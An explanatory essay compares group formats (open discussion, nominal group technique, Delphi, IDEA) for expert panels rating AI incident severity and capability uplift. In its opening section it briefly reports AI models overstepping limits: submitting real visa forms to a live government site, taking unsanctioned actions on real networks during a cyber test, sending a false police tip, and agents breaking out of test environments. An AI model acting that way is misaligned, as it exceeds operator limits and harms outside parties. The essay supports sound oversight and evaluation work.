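# Group formats for expert panels that rate AI incidents and dangerous capabilities: open discussion, nominal group technique, Delphi and the IDEA protocol

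## What do these panels judge, and what makes a rating good?

An expert panel is a small group of specialists who give one rating or estimate that other people will act on. Medicine, grant review, ecology and forecasting have long used such panels. AI laboratories and government safety institutes now ask them how severe an incident was or how much danger a model's test results imply. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did.

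Panellists can reach a rating in several ways. In an open discussion, they talk, with no fixed procedure, until they agree aloud. In the nominal group technique, they first work in silence, then share and discuss their ideas, then vote or estimate in private. Delphi is a survey in rounds, in which anonymous panellists see a summary of the others' answers and reasons and may revise their own. In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), panellists give private estimates with ranges, hold a discussion led by a facilitator, then give revised estimates in private, which are averaged. Most of the controlled evidence on these formats comes from outside AI. What is publicly known about AI panels comes largely from documents that developers and agencies publish about their own judgements.

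### Placing an incident on a scale

Classifying an incident means choosing a severity rating from an ordered scale with a written description of each level. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which scores real events, uses a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The tracker takes its harm categories from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and adds measurable criteria. MIT FutureTech, a research group, used a version with ten categories in its expert survey on 24 AI risks. Three of the ten are shown below.

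| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people |
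| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Data of more than 1 million people, up to a collapse of privacy across a society |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy |

Numbers like these give panellists a firm basis for discussion, but the levels are wide. Each of the middle three covers a hundredfold range of financial loss, and level 4 for physical harm runs from about a hundred deaths to a million, so two panellists can agree on "severe" while picturing events that differ in size by a factor of ten thousand. The money column also has a gap, because a loss of $30 billion falls between levels 4 and 5.

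Other categories define their levels mostly in words. Under democratic norms, level 2 ("minor") covers election interference and widespread misinformation campaigns, the same level as a $10,000 loss. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports, applies a similar CSET-based scale and disclaims any equivalence between levels in different categories. That disclaimer is hard to reconcile with MIT FutureTech's instruction to its experts to use the highest level whenever several harms are possible, because taking the maximum across categories only makes sense if a 3 in one is worse than a 2 in another.

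Some events rate very low in every category. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed one in October 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that a model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model went to a live State Department website and submitted the real form. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports 19 visa applications in August and one in May. The department processed none of them, and an official said that the model had not compromised or hacked any of its systems.

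This incident rates no higher than 1 in any category of the table. It caused no injury, no outage and no known leak of anyone's data, and it presumably cost well under $10,000 in staff time. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) similarly reports "minimal real-world impact" and describes this and similar behaviours as significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents the company had reported in July and September. The White House took a harsher view. Its Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, spoke of "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems" and told developers that reporting such incidents was not optional.

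The people in this exchange disagree about what severity measures, not about the facts. The rating is 1 if severity means harm done, but it is much less obvious if severity means how far a model strayed outside its limits. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. The definition applies whether or not those actions affect an outside party. Hoefer thinks the visa filings look a lot like a control incident. That seems right, though the panel would still have to judge whether the actions were "significant".

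A panel could avoid part of the problem by rating separately how much harm the event did and how serious the hazard behind it is. A hazard is a property or capability of an AI system that could lead to harm that has not yet happened. In the visa case, the hazard is the AI's tendency to use a live system when the practice one breaks, and the next live system might be a payment network. The panel would still have to decide whether twenty filings count as one incident or twenty. This matters because the tracker scores incidents one at a time, and MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* warns that the scale misses diffuse harms that build up over many events.

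### Estimating an uncertain quantity

Other panels estimate a number, usually starting from a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that would help cause serious harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one such test, in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The test also led to an incident when, in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations.

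A capability result of this kind shows what a model can do on a practice network. The people who decide on its release want to know its uplift: the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the harm done, that comes from access to the model. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, break that question into parts. For each route of attack, expected yearly harm is

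E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts per year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h the average harm per success. The harm that AI adds is E[H] with the model minus E[H] without it, summed over all routes. Take some made-up numbers. A thousand attempts a year, with a 2% success rate and $1 million of harm each time, come to $20 million. If the model raises the attempts to 1,200 and the success rate to 3%, the total is $36 million, and the model has added $16 million.

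An evaluation mainly informs the estimate of P, and only loosely. Anterola and colleagues use a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network as the best public proxy, but warn that it does not directly estimate success in real crime. When an attack needs several stages in a row, P is the product of the chances of success at each stage, given that the earlier stages worked. Small disagreements about each stage can therefore produce a large disagreement about P. With five stages, a panellist who gives each an 80% chance gets 33% overall, while one who gives each 90% gets 59%.

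The panel has to get N and h from other sources, and the starting figures are imprecise. One estimate that Anterola and colleagues cite puts worldwide cybercrime damage at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024. The team found too little evidence to support any figure for biological weapons. The inputs to their cyber model are their own illustrative guesses, which they say a mature version would replace with better evidence, including estimates from IDEA panels.

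Someone then has to compare the estimate with a threshold, so estimation also ends in a classification. Laboratories word their thresholds differently. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold requires uplift sufficient for "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's "High" level depends on what the model can do, such as automating a whole attack against a reasonably well defended target. Anterola and colleagues point out that a model can meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's. Two panels with identical test results could therefore give opposite answers and both be right, because their employers had set them different questions.

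### Who convenes the panels, and what they publish

Laboratories have standing committees for this work. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024) names two that guide safety evaluations at Google DeepMind, the Responsibility and Safety Council and the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council. An outsider can't tell from the names whether members write down their views before the chair speaks, or what happens when they disagree. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026 with six reports of concerning behaviour, covers which examples the company will report, how disclosure works and what each report will include.

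Laboratories often express their judgements as comparisons in prose. Anthropic ranked its October cases below the earlier ones in a sentence that began "We consider". It also wrote that two alignment problems appeared "at varying levels of severity" in the earlier cybersecurity incidents, and it singled out the case that worried it most. Neither statement gives a level on a scale, the number of judges or the spread of their opinions, so a reader cannot tell whether the judges were unanimous or split three to two.

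Government bodies also convene panels and write rules for others. AISI published its own account of the Mythos 5 incident in August 2026, and Anthropic published its assessment in October alongside an independent report, so more than one group examined the same behaviour. NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to establish severity scoring for control incidents and near-misses before any occur. They also list "Incident Severity Scores" among the areas for future work, so for now each developer is expected to have its own scale while the agencies have yet to develop a common one.

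Capability thresholds have a similar gap. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve published safety policies and found capability thresholds in nine and accountability mechanisms in all twelve. But Anterola and colleagues note that companies often rely on their own private tests, which makes it hard for anyone else to verify that a model has crossed a threshold.

Research groups and incident databases are more open about their scales. MIT FutureTech publishes the exact question it put to its experts, the full table of levels, the rule for multiple harms, and how the experts on average divided 100 points among the five levels. This openness is easier for a survey about the next five years than for a committee handling a confidential breach. MIT's incident tracker has no panel for each event. Instead, a language-model pipeline reads the incident reports and assigns the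 levels, and MIT advises readers to treat the resulting patterns as indicative.

Outsiders don't usually make their own ratings of AI incidents, so it matters more how a laboratory's group reaches its rating. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, observe that companies now decide how, when and what to report after an AI agent breaks out of its test environment. US state laws require companies to report a narrow class of "critical safety incidents" by set deadlines, but no breakout has so far clearly met that definition. The people who rate an incident therefore often work for the company that would bear the consequences of a high rating.

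### When nobody has the answer key

Accuracy is how close a judgement is to the true value, where that value is known. If a panel estimates a repair bill at $300,000 and the bill comes to $400,000, its error is $100,000. Calibration is how well a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Things that a well-calibrated panellist calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, and her 90% ranges contain the true figure nine times in ten. Calibration can't be judged from a single answer. A forecaster can also be well calibrated but no help with the case at hand, for example by always giving the long-run average. Reliability is the degree to which another panel, or the same one later, would give the same rating.

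Nobody can check how accurate AI panels are on much of what they judge. Uplift is the difference between a world with the model and a world without it, and only one of those happens. If a laboratory responds to a warning by adding safeguards that work, the harm never occurs to confirm the warning, and the panel looks alarmist. A single outcome can rarely refute a forecast of one chance in a thousand. Severity ratings are even harder to check, because there may be no fact to discover beyond the wording of the scale and the way sensible people read it. Even clear harm can go undetected for a while. Another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and Hoefer writes that the company detected it only in late September.

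Reliability can be measured without knowing the correct rating, by having a second panel rate the same case. If the two panels' estimates of the same quantity differ by some amount, their errors must add up to at least that amount, whatever the true value is. However, agreement does not show that the panels are accurate. Two panels that have both read the developer's account first may agree on a 2 and both be wrong.

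So a rating has to be judged partly by its procedure: whether the panellists saw the same evidence, read the levels in the same way, judged before they heard one another, and recorded reasons that an outsider can examine. This standard could reward good paperwork, since a careful procedure can still produce a bad rating. The best available response is an indirect test, in which researchers try the formats on questions whose answers can be checked. A laboratory can then prefer the formats that did well. It is unclear how far those results apply to AI ratings, because reviewing a grant proposal is very different from rating a runaway agent.

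Suppose one panel has to do both tasks after an AI agent under test alters records on an outside organisation's server. The five panellists privately rate the incident out of 5. The chair gives it a 2, and the others give 2, 3, 4 and 4. They must also estimate the cost of the damage.

The cost has a true value, or close to it, which the organisation will know once it has restored its records and paid the bills. Nothing will later settle the rating in the same way. The mean and the median are both 3, a level that only one of the five chose. The 3 also doesn't show whether they disagree about the facts (how many records, and are there backups?) or about the scale (does a loss of control count as severe if it cost little?). The cost estimate also affects the rating. In MIT FutureTech's table, $1 million separates level 2 from level 3, so a panellist whose range for the cost runs from $500,000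 to $2 million cannot pick a level from the money alone. If the five begin with open discussion, the first number they hear may well be the chair's 2.

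## How do open discussion and the nominal group technique reach a rating?

In both open discussion and the nominal group technique (NGT), panellists meet in one room and argue, but the two formats differ in what happens before and after.

### Open discussion

Open discussion has no set rules for what panellists read beforehand, who speaks first or when to stop. Graefe and Armstrong (2010) ran such meetings in a laboratory for *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*. They sat small groups of students around a table, gave each group one form for its estimates and let the members talk however they liked. An AI incident panel would probably start from the investigating team's written account, with the severity scale attached.

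The meeting still has to produce a number. Often the chair sums up ("so we're at a 2") and moves on. A panellist who disagrees then has to contradict the chair in front of everyone, and the chair's own view can easily influence the summary.

Other panels talk until nobody objects. When silence counts as consent, the rating doesn't show whether a panellist changed her mind or just wanted the meeting to end. Seaver (1978), in *Assessing Probability with Multiple Individuals*, used a strict form of this method, in which groups of four had to agree on each probability.

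A show of hands does give a count, but the result can depend on how the chair words the question. In the previous section's invented case, where an AI agent altered an outside organisation's records, the five private ratings were 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4. If the chair asks who favours each level, 2 and 4 tie with two votes each. If the chair asks who would rate the incident at least 3, and then at least 4, three hands go up the first time and two the second, so the result is 3, the highest level with majority support.

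Now suppose this panel talks until nobody objects. The chair speaks first and rates the incident a 2 because the organisation has backups. The other panellist who had a 2 in mind agrees. The one who was thinking of a 3 has now heard two 2s and says she can accept a 2. The remaining two would have said 4, but three colleagues have already agreed on a 2. One of them asks how old the backups are, gets a reasonable answer and doesn't press further. The chair records a 2, although three of the five arrived with a 3 or a 4 in mind.

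### How the order of speaking can decide the outcome

People often say in public what they don't believe in private. *Group-Decision Making With Balanced Procedures* (Boyer-Kassem and Imbert, 2024) cites a classic experiment by Solomon Asch, in which people facing a group that gave a wrong answer to a trivial question went along with it in up to 32% of cases. The paper's own model shows how this can change a vote. Private opinions lie on a scale from 0 to 1, where a "no" counts as 0.25 and a "yes" as 0.75. A panellist at 0.58 leans towards yes, but before her turn she hears two noes and a yes, which average 0.416. If she gives the group's view the same weight as her own, she moves to 0.498, just on the "no" side, so she votes no and the next panellist hears three noes and a yes.

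Experts can defer to earlier speakers even without social pressure. *Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) models experts who answer a yes-or-no question aloud, one after another, and care only about looking well informed once the truth comes out. An expert whose evidence conflicts with colleagues' earlier answers must judge which is more likely to be wrong.

Suppose, for example, that a panel is asked whether a model crosses a capability threshold. Yes and no start out equally likely, and each panellist's own reading of the evidence is right 70% of the time. The first two panellists say yes, which raises the probability of yes to 84%. The third panellist's own reading is no, but combined with the first two answers, it still leaves yes 70% likely, so she says yes. She would have said yes whichever way she read the evidence, so the fourth panellist learns nothing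 from her answer and is in the same position she was in. A panel of twenty could therefore agree unanimously on yes based on only two members' readings of the evidence.

A late speaker can't easily correct for this, because she would have to work out how far the first speaker influenced the second, how far those two influenced the third, and so on (Richardson et al., 2025). The problem may be worse for severity ratings, because a panellist who holds out for a 4 will never be proved right, whereas a correct dissenter in the model eventually is.

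The best field evidence on whether panellists follow one another comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose advisory committees voted aloud in turn on new drugs until the agency moved them to simultaneous voting in 2007. Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used this change to estimate that about half of panellists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way. Panellists actually did so in only about 9% of the votes cast in turn, presumably because earlier votes often agreed with their own view. Both estimates depend on the statistical model because nobody observed the private assessments. They also come from votes on set questions, which resemble a threshold decision more than a rating from 1 to 5.

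One old remedy is to let junior members speak first. In capital cases before the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, the lesser judges gave their opinions first. US Supreme Court justices used to vote from most junior to most senior, but they had already presented their views in the opposite order, which must have undone much of the benefit.

Ottaviani and Sørensen show that the junior-first rule is not always best. In theirKind of setting, a panel might have one senior who is right 80% of the time and two juniors who are each right 70% of the time. The senior speaks first and says yes. Both juniors read the evidence as a no, but each finds the senior's yes more convincing than their own reading and agrees, even though the three readings together favour no. Starting with the juniors would have helped. But suppose the panel has a second senior and the juniors do speak first. If both juniors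 say yes and both seniors privately think no, each senior goes along, because one 80% reading can't outweigh two 70% readings that agree. The panel rates yes, although the four readings together favour no by about three to one.

Ottaviani and Sørensen also find that with five or more experts of nearly equal reputation, no speaking order brings out all the relevant information. A panel of five similar AI specialists therefore can't solve the problem by changing the order in which they speak. Replacing some members with better experts can even make the herding worse.

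According to Boyer-Kassem and Imbert, drawing the order by lot reduces the distortion, but an unlucky draw can still start a cascade. They propose asking for volunteers from each side in turn, first someone for yes and then someone for no, until one side has nobody left. This keeps the count even for as long as possible, and in their simulations the effect of conformity almost disappears. The simulations cover only the final vote and assume that everyone has already settled on a private view. If a chair spent the first half hour arguing for a 2, most of the distortion would have happened before the vote.

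When panellists all vote at once, no voting order can influence them. Pink Sheet's *FDA advisory committee changes* (2007) lists the methods the FDA suggested: a show of hands, "yes" or "no" cards held up together, or written ballots. Boyer-Kassem and Imbert are wary of a show of hands, because people glance at influential colleagues before voting. Cards and written ballots look safer, but only NGT also has panellists commit themselves before the discussion.

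### The original nominal group technique

A "nominal" group is a group in name only, whose members work without spontaneous interaction. In 1971, Delbecq and Van de Ven reviewed research comparing such groups with ordinary discussion groups. According to Seaver, they concluded that combining elements of both should work better than either alone, and they built NGT on that idea.

Their procedure generates ideas and ranks them. McMillan, King and Tully (2016), in *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques*, describe the usual form, for which they cite a recommended maximum of seven people:

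1. The facilitator, who runs the meeting and gives no opinions, sends out one or two questions in advance.
2. Panellists write down their ideas in silence, for up to twenty minutes.
3. Going round the table, each panellist reads out one idea at a time. The facilitator copies it word for word onto a flipchart, and nobody comments. The rounds continue until nobody has anything to add.
4. The panel goes through the list to make sure that everyone understands each idea, and merges those that overlap. Nobody has to agree with an idea for it to stay.
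5. Each panellist privately picks a few ideas, often five, and gives five points to the most important, four to the next and so on. The facilitator adds up the points.

Two panels that both report using NGT may have followed quite different procedures. In *A Test of the Nominal and Delphi Techniques*, Boje and Murnighan (1978) say that groups using the original version alternated between votes and short discussions until they had an obvious favourite. Burton (1987), in *The Acute Susceptibility of Nominal Grouping to Negativity*, describes one version that leaves out the discussion and another that adds a vote before it.

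This version suits a panel that has to list the ways a model could do harm. After the incident in the invented case, the facilitator might ask what else an agent that alters records without permission could damage. One panellist writes "payment systems", another "patient files", and a third "the logs we would use to catch it". All three ideas are written on the flipchart before anyone can call them far-fetched, and hearing one idea may prompt another.

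The points are less useful here than the list. They reflect how many panellists found an idea important, and how important they found it, but they don't measure probability or amount of harm. A rare but catastrophic route to harm that only one specialist understands could get five of a possible 25 points and rank below several familiar, minor problems. A panel that maps hazards should keep the whole list and use the ranking only to decide what to examine first.

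The original nominal group technique is a poor way to set a severity rating. The panel already has its list of answers, the five levels, so it doesn't need to generate one. Voting for a favourite level would also bring back the tie between levels 2 and 4.

### Estimate-talk-estimate

Gustafson and colleagues adapted the technique to numbers in 1973. Their groups judged how strongly a given height suggests that a person is male rather than female, a quantity with a known true value. *When oracles fail*, a later comparison of ways to combine forecasts, credits them with this procedure under the name estimate-talk-estimate. Seaver sets out five steps:

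1. Panellists silently make their own estimates, in one another's presence.
2. They present all the estimates to the group without discussing them.
3. They discuss the estimates, while a leader keeps them on the relevant issues and stops anyone from dominating.
4. Each panellist reconsiders and gives a revised estimate.
5. The leader combines the revised estimates mathematically.

The panelists don't have to agree, because the last step always produces a result. This version suits rating severity and estimating repair costs or the chance that an attack succeeds.

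Researchers have run the middle steps in different ways. Boje and Murnighan had each member give an estimate with one fact or reason, wrote the estimates on a blackboard and collected three rounds of estimates in all. Graefe and Armstrong spread the members over three tables for the private estimates and brought them together only for the discussion. Seaver also tried a version that let members give specific reasons but didn't allow open discussion.

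In the experiment by Gustafson and colleagues, the comparison groups talked first and then gave private estimates, so they differed from the NGT groups only in skipping the estimate before the discussion. The experiment therefore tests the value of writing a number down first. It can't show how NGT compares with a meeting that ends when the chair announces a rating.

The last step is to combine the estimates, and the rule used can change the rating. Suppose the five panellists estimate the damage in the invented case at $300,000, $400,000, $500,000, $800,000 and $4 million. The median, or middle value, is $500,000. The mean is $1.2 million, because one high estimate pulls it up. Gustafson and colleagues used the geometric mean (multiply the five figures and take the fifth root), which here gives about $720,000. In MIT FutureTech's table, financial loss moves from level 2 to level 3 at $1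 million, so the mean gives level 3, while the median and geometric mean give level 2. The facilitator should announce the rule at the start so that the panel can't choose one after seeing the estimates to get the rating it wants.

For the rating, the panellists write down 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4, and the facilitator writes all five on the board. The chair explains about the backups. One of those who wrote a 4 replies that the agent should not have been on that server at all, whatever the repairs cost. One of the two who wrote a 2 changes it to a 3. The revised ratings are 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, and the panel reports the median, 3.

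The open discussion recorded a 2 for the same incident. This example shows only how the formats work. It is no evidence that NGT gives better ratings, because the numbers are invented and the chair may have been right about the 2. The median of the first estimates was also 3, so the panel here could have skipped the discussion and reported the same rating.

### What NGT leaves exposed

The discussion in the middle of NGT is still an ordinary conversation between people who know one another. Panellists hear who argues for what, and someone has to speak first. The chair can still influence the others' final estimates, though not their first ones, which they write privately before the discussion.

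Burton tested how easily discussion moves the final vote. Two classes of students listed and ranked ideas for improving campus parking, voting once before the discussion and once after it. In the second class, two students secretly worked for the experimenter and criticised two middling ideas, which had finished third and fifth in the first class. The two ideas fell from fifth and sixth before the discussion to eighth and ninth after it, even though everyone voted on their own. Across all the ideas, each minute of criticism was associated with a loss of 4.66 points and each minute of praise with a gain of 3.06.

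This was a single small experiment, and the per-minute figures could be partly due to people spending longer criticising ideas that really are bad. Students also have less reason to defend an idea about parking than a specialist has to defend a judgement about a dangerous model. But Burton's critics were only two members of a class of 28, and one determined sceptic in a panel of five has a much larger share of the conversation.

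Knowing who is speaking can also help, because a panellist who has run the server in question deserves more attention on backups than one who hasn't. Seaver considers the source of information potentially important and lists its absence as a weakness of anonymous methods. But people also claim expertise they barely have. In Boje and Murnighan's groups, members tried to sway the others by mentioning an astronomy course when the question was about the diameter of Jupiter, or a bank job handling money when it was about the weight of dollar bills.

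Seating may affect a panel's final vote. In *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, an analysis of FDA panels on heart devices between 1997 and 2005, members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, even when everyone voted at the same time. Simple herding would predict the opposite, since late speakers who follow the crowd should end up in the majority. Early speakers may have framed the debate and won over the middle of the panel. The analysis excluded unanimous votes, so it can't show how often speaking order led to complete agreement.

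A facilitator can reduce some of this by showing all the first estimates at once, without names, and by asking for the reasons behind the highest and lowest before anyone defends a middle estimate. In a panel of five, members will soon work out who gave which estimate, because whoever argues for a rating of 4 probably gave it.

Some organisations want names on the final judgements. In its 2008 guidance on voting, the FDA said secret ballots are generally not appropriate for its committees, because each opinion "should be clearly understood and identified with that expert". An NGT panel can meet that demand by keeping estimates private until everyone has submitted one, then recording each under the panellist's name. But a junior panellist who knows the chair will read the record may still write down the chair's number.

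## How do Delphi and the IDEA protocol reach a rating?

In a nominal group technique meeting, a junior panellist can write down her number in private, but she still has to defend it in front of the chair. Delphi removes the meeting, while the IDEA protocol brings back discussion between two rounds of private estimates and asks panellists for a range as well as a number.

### Delphi

The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, developed Delphi in the late 1940s and first used it mostly to forecast advances in science and technology. By the time Sackman reviewed the method for RAND in *Delphi Assessment* (1974), researchers in the United States, Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan had published hundreds of Delphi studies.

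Delphi has four defining features. Panellists don't know who gave which answer, although the facilitator may publish the list of panellists. They answer the same questions in at least two rounds. Between rounds they receive controlled feedback, meaning the facilitator decides what it contains. The result is a statistical summary, such as the median, so nobody has to approve a joint statement.

The feedback sheet gives the middle answer to each question and some measure of the spread. It may add comments, and the facilitator can ask people with unusually high or low answers to justify them in writing. For the invented case, in which an AI agent altered an outside organisation's records, one panellist's sheet after the first round might look like this:

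| | Severity rating | Cost of the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Your answer | 4 | $800,000 |
| Median | 3 | $500,000 |
| Middle half of answers | 2 to 4 | $400,000 to $800,000 |
| Reason for a low answer | Backups exist | A small team can restore the records in days |
| Reason for a high answer | The agent should never have reached that server | The records feed customers' bills, so expect claims |

The sheet doesn't show that the remark about backups came from the chair, so a panellist who disagrees can judge the argument on its merits. However, some of the chair's influence has passed to the facilitator, because if the facilitator leaves the point about customers' bills off the sheet, the other four may never think of it.

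### When to stop

Some Delphi studies fix the number of rounds in advance. Others continue until the answers stop changing, or until the panel reaches a set level of agreement. In what Sackman calls conventional Delphi, the study director decides when further rounds would add too little convergence to be worth running.

Agreement is a poor stopping rule if the aim is accuracy, because panellists can agree more without knowing more. The five cost estimates in the invented case were $300,000, $400,000, $500,000, $800,000 and $4 million. Suppose nobody learns anything from the feedback, but each panellist moves halfway to the median out of modesty. The estimates become $400,000, $450,000, $500,000, $650,000 and $2.25 million. The middle half of the answers now spans $200,000 instead of $400,000, so agreement has doubled by that measure. The median is still $500,000, so it is no more accurate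 than before.

A required level of agreement can also be too easy or too hard to reach. If 80% of panellists must be within one level of the median, first-round ratings of 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4 meet the requirement before anyone has read a comment. If all five must choose the same level, the survey continues until the panellists with the highest and lowest ratings give in or stop replying, and a dissenter who drops out raises the level of agreement as much as one who is persuaded.

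Stability is a better stopping rule because it lets a panel finish without agreeing. If the ratings are still 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4 after everyone has read the reasons, that split is worth reporting. But answers can be stable because people are tired of the questionnaire. For an AI laboratory, two or three rounds fixed in advance are probably the safest choice, because then nobody can stop the survey when the median suits them.

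### Sackman's critique

Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies and compared the method with professional standards for psychological tests. He found vague questions, no proper definition of "experts", and very few attempts to check forecasts against events. His most serious charge was that only the first round collects independent judgements, because feedback then tells each panellist what the others answered. The agreement that follows may be "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He recommended that companies and government drop conventional Delphi until experiments had shown that it works.

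He anticipated the reply that Delphi is a tool, and that nobody repeats the experiments behind a tool each time they use it. He answered that this is fine for rulers and voltmeters, but that a questionnaire is only as good as the conditions in which someone administers it. He seems right, since two Delphi studies with different wording and different feedback are hardly the same instrument.

Feedback between rounds makes panellists' ratings less independent, but that loss can be worth accepting. Independent errors tend to cancel out in an average, but a panellist who has misread the question, or who doesn't know a relevant fact such as that the backups failed, can't correct her answer until somebody tells her. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, find little evidence on this trade-off, though they report that some researchers think the benefits of feedback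 outweigh the dependence it creates. A panel can also publish its first-round answers beside the final ones, so that readers can see how much panellists changed their ratings.

Sackman's case against experts in general is weaker than his case against Delphi's feedback. He cites a comparison of forecasts of US national output from 1953 to 1963, in which the experts were wrong by $10 billion on average. Assuming that output would grow by as much as in the previous year gave an average error of $12 billion, which he calls effectively the same. But a new kind of AI incident has no earlier data to extrapolate from. He would replace Delphi with rigorous questionnaire research, but that needs a defined population to sample, and a laboratory may have only five people who understand the incident. He says that he has suggested, not proved, that most Delphi results are unreliable.

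### Delphi without rounds, and Delphi with a meeting

Sackman's definition already allowed panellists to answer at an online computer console. In the format now called real-time Delphi, they enter their answers on a website, see the current summary immediately and can revise until the survey closes. This removes the wait between rounds, but the first few answers can steer everyone who logs in later, a problem also found in open discussion. The site can prevent this by hiding the summary from each panellist until she has given a first estimate.

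Other versions, often called modified Delphi, add a meeting. Panellists answer the questionnaire, meet to discuss the summary, and then answer again in private. In the meeting they can question each other more quickly and easily than through written comments, but they can also see who is arguing for what. IDEA is one of these versions.

### The four stages of IDEA

IDEA grew out of Australian government requests for help with biosecurity decisions, and its developers tested the full procedure in a US intelligence forecasting tournament that began in 2011. Some AI risk panels have since used it. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe the stages:

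1. Investigate: panellists research the questions on their own and give a first estimate in private. They may consult anyone they like outside the panel, but not one another.
2. Discuss: the facilitator shows all the estimates under codenames, and the panel talks about why they differ, in person, by phone or in writing.
3. Estimate: each panellist gives a revised estimate, again in private.
4. Aggregate: an analyst combines the revised estimates mathematically.

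The panel doesn't try to reach consensus in the second stage. The facilitator looks for people who have understood the question differently, and asks what would have to happen for the true figure to be very high or very low. These checks can matter more than argument, as one of the guide's examples shows. A group estimated the average number of crown-of-thorns starfish, a coral-eating species, that divers would count in each short survey of a reef. All but one of the best estimates were 0.5 or lower, but one panellist's huge number raised the mean to 10.16. After the discussion, only three people changed their estimates, and the mean fell to 0.32, compared with a true figure of 0.14.

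An outlier like that may just be a misunderstanding. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, put the same starfish question to groups of volunteers, and one participant answered 60. During the discussion the participant apologised, apparently having confused starfish with the percentage of coral cover, and changed the answer to 0.6. Taking the median would have limited the effect of the mistake without anyone finding it, but it would have limited the effect of a correct outlier just as much. The guide therefore advises facilitators to ask about extreme estimates and to discard only those that are plainly impossible.

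The guide also recommends that panellists see background material only after their first estimate, because people anchor on the figures they read. An AI incident panel can't follow this fully, since it needs the facts of the incident before it can judge it. But the laboratory can hand over the logs and withhold the investigating team's rating and cost estimate until the discussion.

### Asking for a range

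For a quantity such as a repair bill, IDEA panellists answer four questions in a fixed order. One of the five panellists in the invented case might reply as follows:

1. Realistically, what is the lowest plausible cost? $100,000.
2. Realistically, what is the highest plausible cost? $900,000.
3. What is your best estimate? $300,000.
4. How confident are you that the true cost lies in your range? 70%.

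Panellists give the extremes first so that they think about how things could turn out unusually well or badly before they settle on a best guess. The word "plausible" discourages useless answers such as zero to infinity. The guide suggests restricting confidence to between 50% and 100%, because a panellist who gives less than 50% is saying that the truth probably lies outside her range, which is rarely what she means.

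Another panellist may give a range with 90% confidence, and the two can't be compared as they stand. The analyst therefore rescales every range to a common level, often 80%. With best estimate B, lowest L, highest U and stated confidence C in per cent, the new limits are

lower limit = B − (B − L) × 80/C

upper limit = B + (U − B) × 80/C

For the panellist above, 80/70 is about 1.14, so the lower side of her range grows from $200,000 to about $229,000 and the upper side from $600,000 to about $686,000. Her 80% range therefore runs from about $71,000 to $986,000. If she had been only 50% confident, the formula would have given a lower limit of minus $20,000, which the analyst would have raised to zero.

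Participants choose their own confidence level, and researchers rescale the ranges afterwards, because an earlier experiment found that people were less overconfident with this procedure. Both the guide and the reef study cite that experiment.

The formula is used for convenience and has no deep justification. If this panellist's uncertainty followed a bell curve on each side of her best estimate, rescaling from 70% to 80% would take a factor of 1.24, and her upper limit would be about $1.04 million. The boundary between levels 2 and 3 in MIT FutureTech's table is $1 million, so the choice of method determines whether her range crosses it. Hemming and colleagues say in the guide that more complex methods make little difference to the graphs or the discussion, which are the main purpose of rescaling at that stage. They also tell panellists to correct any rescaled range that doesn't match their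 view. A panel whose estimate is near a threshold should check that everyone does this.

For the probability of a single event, panellists give only a lowest, a highest and a best figure. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* describes how researchers used this form to ask how likely a published finding is to hold up when someone repeats the study. Panellists don't answer a fourth question because it would ask how confident they are in their own degree of confidence.

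### Combining the estimates

IDEA panels usually give everyone equal weight. The analyst takes separate means of the panellists' lower limits, best estimates and upper limits. This is easy to do and explain, but it can hide disagreement. Suppose one panellist's range for the cost is $100,000 to $200,000 and another's is $800,000 to $1 million. The averaged range is $450,000 to $600,000, which doesn't overlap either.

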